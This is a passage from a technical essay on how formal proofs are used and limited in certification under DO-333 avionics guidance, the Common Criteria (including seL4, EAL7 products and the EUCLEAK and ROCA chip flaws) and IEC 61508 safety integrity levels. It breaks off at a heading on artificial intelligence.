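Most proofs concern source code, but the aircraft runs executable code. The applicant therefore has to show that the compiler preserved the proved property. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that engineers usually do this by restricting the language features that programmers may use, setting the compiler to keep the program's structure, and tracing pieces of executable code back to the source. Engineers could instead qualify the compiler, but few do because of the effort.

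A proof executes no code, so DO-333 replaces coverage analysis with four activities. Suppose a function should limit the commanded angle of an elevator to 20 degrees up or down. One requirement is that a command within the limits passes through unchanged, and another is that a command above 20 degrees produces 20.

The first activity is to confirm that a proof fully covers each requirement and that all the proof's assumptions hold. Here a tool might prove that the code satisfies both requirements for every possible input.

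But no requirement covers commands below minus 20 degrees, so the code could return anything for them and the proof would still succeed. The second activity would expose this gap, because the applicant must show that the requirements specify an output for every input. In the 2010 draft, an applicant who could not show this had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

The third activity is a search for unintended connections between inputs and outputs. If the elevator angle depended on the cabin temperature, either the code would be wrong or a requirement would be missing.

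The last activity is a search for code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover branch that can never run. DO-333 assigns this search to human review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical tool for finding such code would inevitably miss some of it, and the standard does not accept unsound tools.

These activities do not show that the requirements are right. If the safe limit for the elevator were 15 degrees, the function could still pass all four.

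### Qualifying the proof tool

A bug in a proof tool could lead engineers to accept a faulty program, so they have to qualify the tool unless they check its output in another way. Since 2011, a separate document, DO-330, has described how to do this. Airbus had earlier qualified three formal tools as verification tools under DO-178B. According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, engineers ran each tool on a set of representative cases and checked that it gave the expected results. Even a proof that covers every input of a flight program therefore relies on testing of the tool that produced it.

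NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, a study that Rockwell Collins led from 2014 to 2016, began from the observation that formal tools had rarely been qualified. The team simulated qualification for Kind 2, a model checker, and investigated a way to avoid qualifying such a complicated program. Kind 2 would output its reasoning as a certificate, a separate program would check the certificate, and the applicant would qualify only that second program. An error in Kind 2 could still produce a bad certificate, but a correct certificate checker would reject it.

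Kestrel Technology led a parallel NASA study, also titled *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. It simulated qualification for the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation tool CodeHawk, and assessed theoretical problems that might make formal tools unsound. Both studies were trials that gave no tool credit on a real aircraft.

### Which tests a proof can replace

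Proof can replace a large part of the checking of individual pieces of code, but much less of the checking of the finished system.

| Check | What a proof can replace | What engineers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, design and source code | Checks of consistency and compliance, where both items are in formal notation | Review whether the formal requirements express what people intended |
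| Tests of single functions against low-level requirements | These tests, if the proved properties carry over to the executable code | Justify the assumptions and check the compiler's output |
| Robustness tests | Tests of abnormal inputs, including tests for run-time errors | Decide which abnormal conditions to consider |
| Measurements of running time and memory use | An analysis of the executable code can establish upper limits | Justify the model of the processor |
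| Structural coverage analysis | The four alternative activities | Review the code for unreachable parts |
| Integration tests on the target computer | Some individual properties | Run the software on the real hardware |

Proof is better than testing for some requirements. For example, a proof may establish that a program never enters a certain state, which a finite set of tests generally cannot. Brown and colleagues nevertheless expected testing to remain mandatory and to remain the main way of verifying executable code.

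Souyris and colleagues give two reasons for keeping tests on the real computer. First, engineers have to confirm that the hardware and software work together, which a proof about source code does not address. Second, manufacturers often develop a new flight-control computer along with its software, and the long software test campaigns uncover faults in the new hardware. Dropping too many tests might mean finding those faults later.

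NASA funded worked examples to show applicants and authorities what evidence under DO-333 could look like. In the resulting *DO-333 Case Studies*, engineers from Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. They focused on evidence for the verification objectives in section 6 of DO-178C, which include reviews of the requirements, design and code as well as testing. They did not attempt a complete certification, which would also have required evidence on matters such as planning and configuration management.

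The three techniques have different strengths and limits. Theorem proving can establish detailed properties of a formal model. Engineers may find the proof difficult or impossible to construct, but once they have it, a computer can easily check it. Model checking is automatic and produces an example of the failure if a property doesn't hold. However, a complex model may exceed the tool's capacity, leaving engineers without an answer. Abstract interpretation can handle a whole program and needs little input from engineers, but each tool checks for a particular kind of property. A tool that checks for the absence of run-time errors, for example, would not establish that a guidance system selects the right mode.

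### Airbus and Dassault

Since 2002, Airbus has used a method called unit proof on some of its most critical software. The method replaced some of the tests of individual functions on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a function as logical conditions on what must be true before and after it runs. A programmer writes the function in C. A theorem prover named Caveat then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions for all inputs, and the engineer examines any proof that fails.

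Airbus had to persuade the authorities that this was as good as testing with full coverage. It used proofs and reviews to show that the requirements specified every output under every condition. It also examined the executable code to confirm that the compiler had preserved the proved properties, and reviewed the source by hand for unreachable code.

Unit proof covers one function at a time. If that function calls another, the prover uses a simplified substitute for the second, so unit proof can miss an error in which one programmer misunderstood what another's function does. In 2009, Airbus was developing proofs for groups of functions to catch such errors, but had not yet worked out how to justify their coverage to the authorities. Airbus engineers wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language, and in 2013 the company still verified them by testing.

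According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the software changes. They give no figure for the saving. The article's five authors include employees of Airbus, Dassault and a vendor of proof tools, who have a stake in the method.

Airbus treated only some of its formal tools as replacements for tests. The most famous proof in aviation software, which showed that the A340's flight-control software had no run-time errors, came from Astrée. Moy and Ledinot exclude that kind of analysis from the techniques that Airbus regarded as an alternative to testing.

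Dassault Aviation had the narrower aim of proving robustness. From 2004 it experimented with such proofs for the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The units it analyzed averaged about 50,000 lines of C, which a tool had generated from graphical models. Besides the absence of run-time errors, Dassault had a few hundred properties to prove, most of which required a value to stay within a range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of these properties, and theorem provers handled the rest.

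An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis. Checking the same properties by hand took a month for every release, so Dassault saved no time on the first release and about a month on each later one. The expert could be needed again if the algorithms changed substantially. The proofs replaced human analysis, because Dassault had never checked these properties by testing. Such tests would have been costly to design and their results inconclusive.

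Airbus later tried to extend proof to much more of its software. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reported that verification accounted for about 70% of development costs and that formal methods had so far done little to reduce them. Designers still wrote most requirements informally, and engineers spent much of their time preparing inputs for the tools. Airbus therefore created its own formal languages for designs and was introducing them on all new avionics software projects. It aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but had not yet done so.

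Under the new process, Airbus either proves or tests each function, and engineers can switch methods without rewriting the requirement. Proof is automatic for C code that is simple enough, although engineers may have to supply facts about the program's loops. Airbus tests assembly code and unusual C code. It also uses a compiler whose developers formally proved that it preserves the meaning of programs, so Airbus can skip the comparison of source and executable code that level A normally requires.

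### What proofs have missed

According to Rushby, no passenger aircraft had crashed because of a software error by 2011. Two years later, Moy and Ledinot made the more careful statement that since 1992 nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements. The 737 MAX crashes contradict Rushby's statement if it is extended to the present, but arguably not Moy and Ledinot's. MCAS lowered the nose when its sensor reported a high angle of attack, as Boeing had intended. A proof that the code met this requirement would have succeeded, but it would not have prevented either crash.

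Brown and colleagues report general agreement that most software errors now originate in requirements. Writing requirements in formal notation helps somewhat, because the writers have to settle questions they might otherwise leave to the programmer. A tool can then find contradictions and gaps in the requirements.

Other errors lie outside the proved code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with computer-checked proofs. In such systems, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages arrive late. The researchers found 16 bugs, none in the protocols the developers had verified.

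Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. In one system, Verdi, this code was written as if a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of one arrived. In another, Chapar, the algorithm was proved correct for a reliable network, but the servers communicated through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old.

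Two bugs were in specifications. The specification of the third system, IronFleet, did not guarantee that the server would carry out each request exactly once, so the server could act twice on a duplicated message. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. Two could make a tool accept an incorrect program, and one prevented verification.

Fonseca and colleagues saw their results as evidence for verification. Distributed protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and many of the known bugs they examined in mature systems without proofs were in the protocols. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on the safety engineers' mailing list, objected that a short summary of the study might mislead readers because it left this out. But a crash affects people who depend on a server wherever the bug lies. The sample was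 also small, and the verified systems were prototypes that no certifier had examined.

DO-333 addresses several of these weaknesses. An applicant would have had to justify the assumption that the network never duplicates messages, and tests on the real network might have refuted it. Tool qualification might have caught the errors in the verification tools if the sample cases had triggered them. Engineers can also direct tests at the boundaries of a proof. Most of the bugs in the study were in a few hundred lines of interface code, and Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

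Tests of compilers gave a similar result. In 2011, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The compilers they tested included CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

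Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which reads and interprets the C code and which the proof did not then cover. It also exposed an error in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, although the next tool in the chain rejected it. In the stages that the developers had proved correct, the Utah group found none of the optimization errors that it had found in every other compiler it tested. After the developers made repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further case in which CompCert produced wrong code.

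## Security products: formal proof at the highest Common Criteria levels

A bank card issuer has to assume that someone will attack the card, because a thief may hold it for weeks and study it in a laboratory. Aircraft certifiers do not normally have to make that assumption about a flight-control computer. Governments certify security products such as bank cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408. The standard requires formal proof at its two highest levels and sets no failure probability at any level.

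### How an evaluation works

The developer first writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the requirements it meets. A simple example is the one for the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a metal box that passes data from one network to another but never back. Police can use it to bring intercepted telephone data into a secret network without letting secrets out. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) lists only one threat, that someone on the receiving side sends data back through the box, by accident or on purpose.

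The security target also defines the product's boundary and relies on assumptions about everything outside it. Fox Crypto, the developer, assumes that the two networks have no other connection and that the buyer guards the device as strictly as the more sensitive network requires. It also assumes that nobody on the receiving side can control the power supply, since switching the power on and off would send a signal back.

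A developer can choose its own requirements, as Fox did, or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. An accredited laboratory then examines the product and its documents. A certifier reviews the laboratory's conclusions and issues the certificate under a national scheme. For the diode, the laboratory was Riscure and the certifier was TrustCB, both in the Netherlands. In France the certifier is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, whose certificates confirm that the product has the security characteristics its developer defined, and that the evaluators were competent and impartial. TrustCB's *Certificate* (2023) applies only to named versions of the diode in the configuration that Riscure evaluated, and TrustCB gives no warranty.

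The certificate also states an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Heiser (2007), in *Your system is secure?*, cautions that a higher level means a more thorough search for weaknesses but does not guarantee more security. At the time, versions of Windows and Linux had certificates at EAL4.

### Why there is no probability target

The case for giving software a failure rate depends on inputs arriving at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a chip reveals its secret key on one input in a billion billion. Fed a thousand random inputs per second, it would take about 30 million years on average to reveal the key. An attacker who works out which input it is can get the key on the first try, and can then use the same input on every chip of that model.

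A product may also have a clean record only because no skilled attacker has tried to break it. Past failures are therefore little help in predicting the next attack, and evaluators grade the search for weaknesses instead. The standard has a scale for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, separate from the overall level. At AVA_VAN 5, evaluators attack the product methodically with advanced techniques.

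### What EAL6 and EAL7 require

A developer describes the product in up to four layers. The security policy states what must never happen, the functional specification describes what the product does at its interfaces, the design explains how its parts achieve this, and the implementation is the code or circuit. The table takes the levels' names mostly from ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) and the required documents from a summary by the seL4 project, which maintains a formally verified operating-system kernel. "Semi-formal" means written in a notation with fixed rules but without a full mathematical basis.

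| Level | Name | Policy | Functional specification | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | – | Basic | – | – |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | – | Security-enforcing parts | Basic | – |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | – | Complete summary | Architectural | – |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | – | Complete | Modular | Supplied to the evaluators |
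| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | – | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Supplied to the evaluators |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Fully mapped to the design |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal | Formal | Formal at the high level | Fully mapped to the design |

At EAL6, only the security policy has to be formal. The developer builds a mathematical model of the policy and proves that the model's rules preserve the intended property, for example that one program can never read memory reserved for another. The developer must also show that the functional specification matches the model, but doesn't have to prove it formally, because the specification is only semi-formal.

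At EAL7, the developer also writes a formal functional specification and a formal high-level design, and proves that they correspond to the policy. Below the high-level design, the developer has to map the detailed design to the code and demonstrate that they agree, but does not have to prove anything about either.

The Common Criteria require stricter testing as they add proofs, whereas DO-333 lets a proof replace certain tests in aviation. At EAL6, independent testers may check a sample of the developer's tests. At EAL7, they must check all of them, and the developer must also test down to the level of the implementation. A formal model therefore adds to the developer's costs, and the developer gains only a higher grade in return.

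### A proof that goes further: seL4

Heiser thought it was a mistake not to require formal proof of the code at the highest level, EAL7. He argued that testing cannot show that no bugs remain, so even a product certified at EAL7 probably contains security flaws, and its certificate may create a false sense of security. He presumed that code proofs had been considered infeasible when the standard was written. The kernels then under evaluation at EAL6 or EAL7 had perhaps 4,000 lines of code, which was already huge for formal verification.

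His research group in Australia was attempting a larger one. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and how they communicate. A useful microkernel needs 7,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The group wrote a formal specification of what the kernel should do, then a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and finally the kernel in C. At each step, they set out to prove that the more detailed version kept all the relevant properties of the one before it. Heiser had an interest in the result because he had co-founded a company that sold systems based on related kernels. But the group succeeded, and the proofs now also cover the binary that the processor runs, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

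The seL4 project argues that its proofs exceed what EAL7 requires. This is true for the development documents in the table, but those documents are only one of six classes of evidence. The others include tests, vulnerability analysis and control of the development process. The project acknowledges that the proofs do not meet all of a product's security objectives.

seL4 itself does not appear to have a Common Criteria certificate. The project's page on certification mentions none and presents the proofs as evidence for companies that want to certify products built on the kernel. That is a plausible reason for the kernel to go without one. A certificate covers one version of one product in one configuration, so somebody would have to pay a laboratory to examine the other five classes of evidence, and the company building a router or a car on seL4 would still need to have its own product evaluated.

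### The products certified at EAL7

National certificates document at least three products at EAL7: two data diodes and one operating system. For comparison, the sec-certs *Common Criteria* database held 6,995 records of certified products in mid-2026.

The Fox diode has the longest history. The Dutch scheme certified an earlier version in June 2010, according to sec-certs, and the current certificate runs from September 2023 to September 2028. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI (2026), has certified the other diode, from the Danish company Arbit, until February 2031.

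A diode is about the easiest product to verify formally. The Fox model has no software, firmware or memory, and nobody can change its function after manufacture. A light source feeds the single optical fiber to the receiving network, and nothing at that end of the box can turn incoming light into an electrical signal. The two rules of its formal policy allow information to flow from upstream to downstream and forbid it to flow back. Most of the confidence in the device comes from the physics, and the proof confirms that the designers described it correctly.

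The operating system, ProvenCore, is a better test of what the method can do. ANSSI (2019) certified version 1.0 at EAL7 in May of that year, after an evaluation by the laboratory Trusted Labs. The French company Prove & Run had started developing the system in 2009. Bolignano says in a company presentation, *Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base*, that Prove & Run proved the system down to the code, so ProvenCore also went beyond what EAL7 requires. He mentions an earlier EAL7 certificate for a smart-card operating system, which would make a fourth product.

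Under the worldwide recognition agreement, authorities in other countries are obliged to accept the evidence behind the Fox certificate only up to EAL2. An agreement among European certifiers raises that limit to EAL4 for its members. A foreign agency that wants to rely on the formal proof has to choose to trust the Dutch evaluators, since neither agreement requires it to.

### Smart cards

Chip makers use formal models more routinely. French certifiers approved a Samsung smart-card chip at EAL6 in 2019, and the German scheme certified Infineon chips at EAL6 in 2024 and 2025, according to sec-certs. All of these certificates carry a "+" or the word "augmented," which means the developer met some requirement beyond the standard package.

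The formal model covers only part of such a chip. Infineon's *M7893 B11 Security Target Lite EAL6+* requires the model to cover the rules on which program may access which memory, and a list of protections such as detecting corrupted data, resisting physical tampering and failing into a secure state. The certificate also covers cryptographic functions, including RSA key generation and message signing with ECDSA, but neither of these is on the list for the formal model. A December 2025 security target in the sec-certs database, for a card that runs small Java programs, has a similar gap. The developer proved that the list of registered programs does not change while the card is running, but left the commands that install and delete programs outside the model.

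IBM tried to reach EAL7, the highest level, with Caernarvon, a smart card operating system that could run programs from companies that did not trust one another. *Lessons Learned Building the Caernarvon High-Assurance Smart Card Operating System* (Karger, McIntosh and colleagues, 2010) describes a project that began with seven organizations in five countries. The system had about 47,000 lines of code and several thousand pages of documentation.

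Formal modeling accounted for an estimated 10% of the cost over four years, compared with 24% for testing and 44% for writing and documenting the system. The modeling exposed a security problem in the earlier, informal version of the policy. A code review caught a shortcut in the signature software that would have let an attacker recover secret keys, and an analysis tool found about a dozen bugs in the file system that extensive testing had missed. Karger and colleagues recommended using many kinds of tools, and thought that proofs about the code, like those for seL4, would have strengthened their case.

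Karger and colleagues concluded that an EAL7 operating system was technically feasible, but the only certificate they report is for Caernarvon's cryptographic library, at EAL5+. They had finished the library first so that a partner could sell it and keep the project funded. Finding customers was harder than the engineering. American policy called for government identity cards that strongly resisted fraud and tampering, but purchases required only EAL4 or EAL5. Karger's team argued that the cheaper, less secure product will win as long as buyers accept those levels. Companies will not build more secure products without a government requirement, which governments cannot impose until such products exist.

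### Two failures in certified chips: ROCA and EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) names ROCA among the most important recent vulnerabilities that independent researchers have found in chips of this kind. Nemec, Sys and colleagues disclosed it in 2017. An Infineon software library, used in devices certified at EAL5+, generated RSA keys from prime numbers that were not random enough. For common key lengths, an attacker who had only the public key could work out the private one at a practical cost.

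EAL5 requires no formal model, so ROCA does not show that a proof was wrong. A formal model at EAL6 might not have caught the flaw, judging by the M7893, whose developer left key generation out of the model. That chip's security target requires generated keys to meet the RSA standard's definition of a valid private key. A key made from predictable primes can meet that definition, so evaluators who checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong.

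EUCLEAK affected chips with stronger certificates. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, examined the YubiKey 5, a small device used to sign in to online accounts. It contains the M7893 chip, which BSI had certified at EAL6+. The time taken by one step in Infineon's ECDSA software depended on a secret number. With a few minutes of physical access, Roche could measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions and later calculate the secret key, which is enough to clone the device for that account. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche still considers it safer to sign in with an affected YubiKey than without one, because the device protects against phishing and the attack requires skill and physical possession.

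In the 14 years the flaw existed, from 2010 to 2024, Infineon chips with the vulnerable software went through about 80 evaluations and almost 30 smaller reviews to maintain existing certificates. The evaluations were at AVA_VAN 5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, or at AVA_VAN 4 for the security chips used in computers. Roche gives no such count for ROCA.

The 80 evaluations are weaker evidence than 80 independent successes would be. The evaluators were examining versions of the same software, probably with similar methods, so what one laboratory overlooked, the next was likely to overlook too. This is the same common-cause problem as with the two hydraulic pumps. Littlewood and Strigini's rule would put the chance of failure in the next evaluation at one in 82, but only if the previous 80 were counted as independent successes.

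The formal model of the M7893 did not cover ECDSA signing, but it did cover general requirements on information flow and internal data transfer, which card makers use to address leaks of this sort. A model of the policy can include the requirement that secrets must not leak, but how long a step takes depends on the implementation, and neither EAL6 nor EAL7 requires a proof about the implementation. Because the software calculated the right signatures, a proof of the code would have ruled out the flaw only if its specification restricted timing as well as results. The formal evidence therefore did not address the timing leak behind EUCLEAK, which the tests were supposed to catch but missed.

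Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey) and the French and German certifiers in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May. Infineon had a working fix by July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by BSI had to be certified again because they met the security criteria only with updated software.

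### The American and European schemes

The United States has moved away from the high levels. Its scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, accepts commercial products only if they conform exactly to a protection profile that the partnership has approved. Officials considered the older evaluations slow, expensive and hard to compare, since each vendor wrote its own security target and laboratories could judge similar products differently. A profile for network equipment, for example, sets the same requirements and tests for every vendor. In June 2026, sec-certs listed a new American certificate for Juniper's network software as EAL1.

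The international agreement follows the same approach. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries recognize certificates based on jointly developed profiles, with assurance activities up to EAL4. Without such a profile, they recognize only EAL1 and EAL2. Profiles make evaluations easier to repeat, but they leave vendors little commercial reason to produce a formal model.

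Europe has kept the higher levels and is replacing its national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which is meant to make one certificate valid throughout the EU. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. The changeover is still under way. Germany issued the Arbit diode's 2026 certificate under its own scheme, while France issued EUCC certificates in May and June 2026 for travel-document software at EAL4+ and EAL5+. ANSSI's catalogue includes products from both the old and new schemes.

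The EUCC has two grades, "substantial" and "high," which depend on the vulnerability analysis. The "high" grade requires at least AVA_VAN 3 but no formal proof. Most of the chips affected by EUCLEAK had passed AVA_VAN 5. The EUCC also requires certificate holders to watch for newly discovered vulnerabilities and analyze their impact on the certified product.

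## Industrial and railway control: failure rates and recommended methods in IEC 61508

A chemical plant may have a valve that shuts off the supply when a storage tank gets too full. The valve usually stays open, but people nearby depend on it to close in the rare event that other protections fail. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the electronics and software in such safeguards. It sets a target failure probability for the hardware, as in aviation, and lists recommended techniques for the software.

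Engineers used to build these safeguards from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers reached factories in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety work, according to the Norwegian university text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). Software faults could stay hidden for years, and anyone with access could change the program. The IEC published the standard in 1998 to settle how to use the controllers safely, and the current edition dates from 2010. Manufacturers usually hire private firms, such as exida or the German TÜV companies, to certify their products. Committees have also derived standards from IEC 61508 for particular industries, including process plants, cars and railways.

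### The four safety integrity levels

The work begins with a risk analysis. Suppose a tank starts to overfill about once a year, and the owner and the authorities can accept a spill once in 200 years. The shut-off function can fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which puts it at safety integrity level 2. The level depends on the probability of failure per demand if a function faces less than one demand a year on average, and on dangerous failures per hour if demands are more frequent or the function runs continuously.

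| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are consistent at the boundary between them, which is one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 causes an accident about once per hundred million hours.

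Ladkin uses the example of the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver collapses. If one driver a year collapsed across a railway, a SIL 4 handle would fail about once in 10,000 years. He thinks this is needlessly strict and would accept SIL 2 or 3. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions have to meet it because little else prevents trains from colliding.

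A level applies to a single function, not a whole system. Ladkin describes air traffic control as about a hundred subsystems. If each just met the strictest rate that the standard recognizes, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the whole system could fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour, but typical targets for it are 10⁻⁸ or lower. The standard also assigns no level to a function that is allowed to fail dangerously as often as once in 10,000 hours, so it gives no guidance on how to build one, although even that rate may be hard to achieve.

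### Why the common cause dominates

Suppose the tank has one level sensor, which fails without anyone noticing once per million hours on average (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour). Mechanics test it every 10,000 hours (τ), or about every fourteen months. As with the standby pump on an aircraft, the chance that it has already failed grows between tests, here from zero to λτ, or one in a hundred. The average is half of that:

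λτ/2 = 5 × 10⁻³

One sensor therefore reaches SIL 2. The owner now adds a second, identical sensor, and either of them can close the valve. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t after a test is (λt)². Averaged over the whole interval, this comes to a third of its final value:

(λτ)²/3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

On paper, the pair has jumped to SIL 4. But suppose common causes, such as a deposit from the liquid or a technician who calibrates both wrongly, account for one sensor failure in twenty. Engineers call this fraction β. The probability then has an independent part and a common part:

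((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 = 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

The pair is now at SIL 3, and common causes account for about 90% of its failure probability. A third identical sensor would hardly help, because it would make the contribution from independent failures negligible but leave the contribution from common causes at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Common causes matter more as components become more reliable. The ratio of the common part to the independent part is roughly 1.5β/λτ, so the common part is larger once β exceeds about 0.7% with these sensors, or 0.07% with sensors ten times as reliable. Above that threshold, the owner gains more by making the sensors different, for example by using two measuring principles or two maintenance crews, than by buying better ones. The result then depends mainly on β, which is much harder to measure than λ because common-cause failures are rare. Part 6 of the standard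 has a checklist for estimating β. According to IEC, the third edition of Part 2, now close to publication, adds requirements on common-cause failures.

Besides the calculation, the standard requires a minimum amount of redundancy for the level, which a manufacturer can reduce by supplying good field data. There is no agreed amount of data, but exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. Lundteigen calculates that a thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a hardware or software upgrade may invalidate the record.

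The owner must then keep checking the figure for as long as the plant runs, often 10 to 30 years. Staff record every failure, classify it and recalculate the probability. If the sensors are less reliable than expected, the owner can test them more often or replace them.

### What the standard requires of software

Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, has tables of techniques instead of such a calculation. The tables cover each stage of development and grade each technique at each level. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why, and one who uses a "not recommended" technique has to justify it. A developer can swap a "recommended" technique for a comparable one without giving a reason. Strongly typed programming languages, in which the compiler catches many mistakes, are highly recommended at every level. Systematic checking for error-prone language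 features is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

IEC 61508 makes no recommendation on formal methods at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. In Part 2, which covers the design of the electronics, the designer must choose at least one method from a group that includes formal methods, checklists, simulation and inspections. A designer can therefore comply at any level without a formal proof.

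Higher levels also call for more rigor and more independent checking. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), a guide for assessors from The 61508 Association, reproduces the three grades of evidence in an informative annex to Part 3. Tests based on the tester's judgment belong to the lowest grade, tests with a measure of coverage to the middle one, and formal proof to the highest. The annex suggests the lowest grade for SIL 1 and 2, the middle one for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available for SIL 4. One independent person may be enough to assess the software at SIL 1, but SIL 4 calls for an independent organization.

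Part 3 has no equivalent of DO-333's conditions for replacing a test with a proof. A developer who wants to replace a highly recommended test with a proof has to write a justification and persuade the assessor, and another assessor may not accept the same justification.

### Ladkin's objections

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist who has worked with the German committee on the standard, has criticized the software part of IEC 61508 for years. He questions the meaning of "formal methods" and the evidence for the listed techniques, and he argues that the result cannot be checked.

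*The Use of Formal Methods* points out that the term "formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, yet the tables in IEC 61508 list it next to reliability block diagrams, a single well-defined calculation. The paper imagines a company that gives the proof to a summer intern who wants to learn the tool. She proves that the design meets the requirements, and the company can arguably claim to have used formal methods. But she may have misunderstood the requirements or the tool, the engineers may have changed the design after she checked it, and nobody has compared the design with the code. Ladkin and colleagues drew up 26 specific tasks to replace the term, such as proving that the design fulfils the safety requirements or that the source code is free of certain run-time errors. In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2010) wanted developers to state which tasks they had performed,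 with which tools, and what property of the software each task had established.

His second objection is that nobody has shown that any listed technique produces software of a particular quality, let alone that a set of techniques produces a failure rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Typical safety-critical code contains about one error per thousand lines, and some companies that use formal methods throughout reduce this to one in 25,000. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would still have four errors, and an assessor can rarely predict how often they would cause a dangerous failure. Some companies can demonstrate the quality of their code from their own records, but those records also reflect the company's culture and the continuity of its staff, which the tables do not cover.

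Testing cannot fill the gap, for the same reason that it cannot confirm the aviation limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets even the upper end of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one machine. The upper end of SIL 4 would take a thousand times as long. The testers also have to notice every failure, and the inputs have to match those of future use. Manufacturers sometimes rely instead on a product's service record, an argument known in the standard as "proven in use". Ladkin finds the guidance on such claims nearly useless for software because the same conditions are so hard to meet. According to IEC, the third edition rewrites that guidance and adds explanations and examples.

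Ladkin wanted a scale from about 10⁻³ failures per hour down to 10⁻⁵, because testers can confirm rates in that range. Developers would have to demonstrate each level by statistical testing. A claim of a lower rate would need the test result for 10⁻⁵ plus evidence of correct proofs from requirements down to executable code. He admitted that he had not worked out what this extra evidence should be.

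Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, saw more promise in work by Littlewood and Rushby on systems with two different software channels. One channel is complex and does the normal work. The other only brings the system to a safe state, and is so simple that it may be perfect. If tests support a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the first channel, and an assessor puts the probability that the second is imperfect at 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶. The assessor must then add the probability that one mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both channels. For this Ladkin used 10⁻⁵, a limit on such claims from the British nuclear industry, which brought the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. As with the two level sensors, the common cause accounts for about 90% of the total.

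Defenders of the levels answer that Ladkin expects the wrong thing from them. Lundteigen explains that a failure probability leaves out some kinds of failure and doesn't help an engineer choose a programming language or a review procedure. A SIL guides those choices by setting requirements, which are stricter and more numerous for a SIL 3 function than for a SIL 1 function. The requirements are meant to keep the effect of design errors negligible compared with the hardware target.

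This is a reasonable defense of grading, and other industries grade software in much the same way. It does not answer the second objection, because nobody measures whether the remaining errors are negligible. Certificates can also mislead readers, because "SIL 3" on a controller suggests less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, but for the software it means that an assessor was satisfied with how the developers worked.

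### The third edition and artificial intelligence

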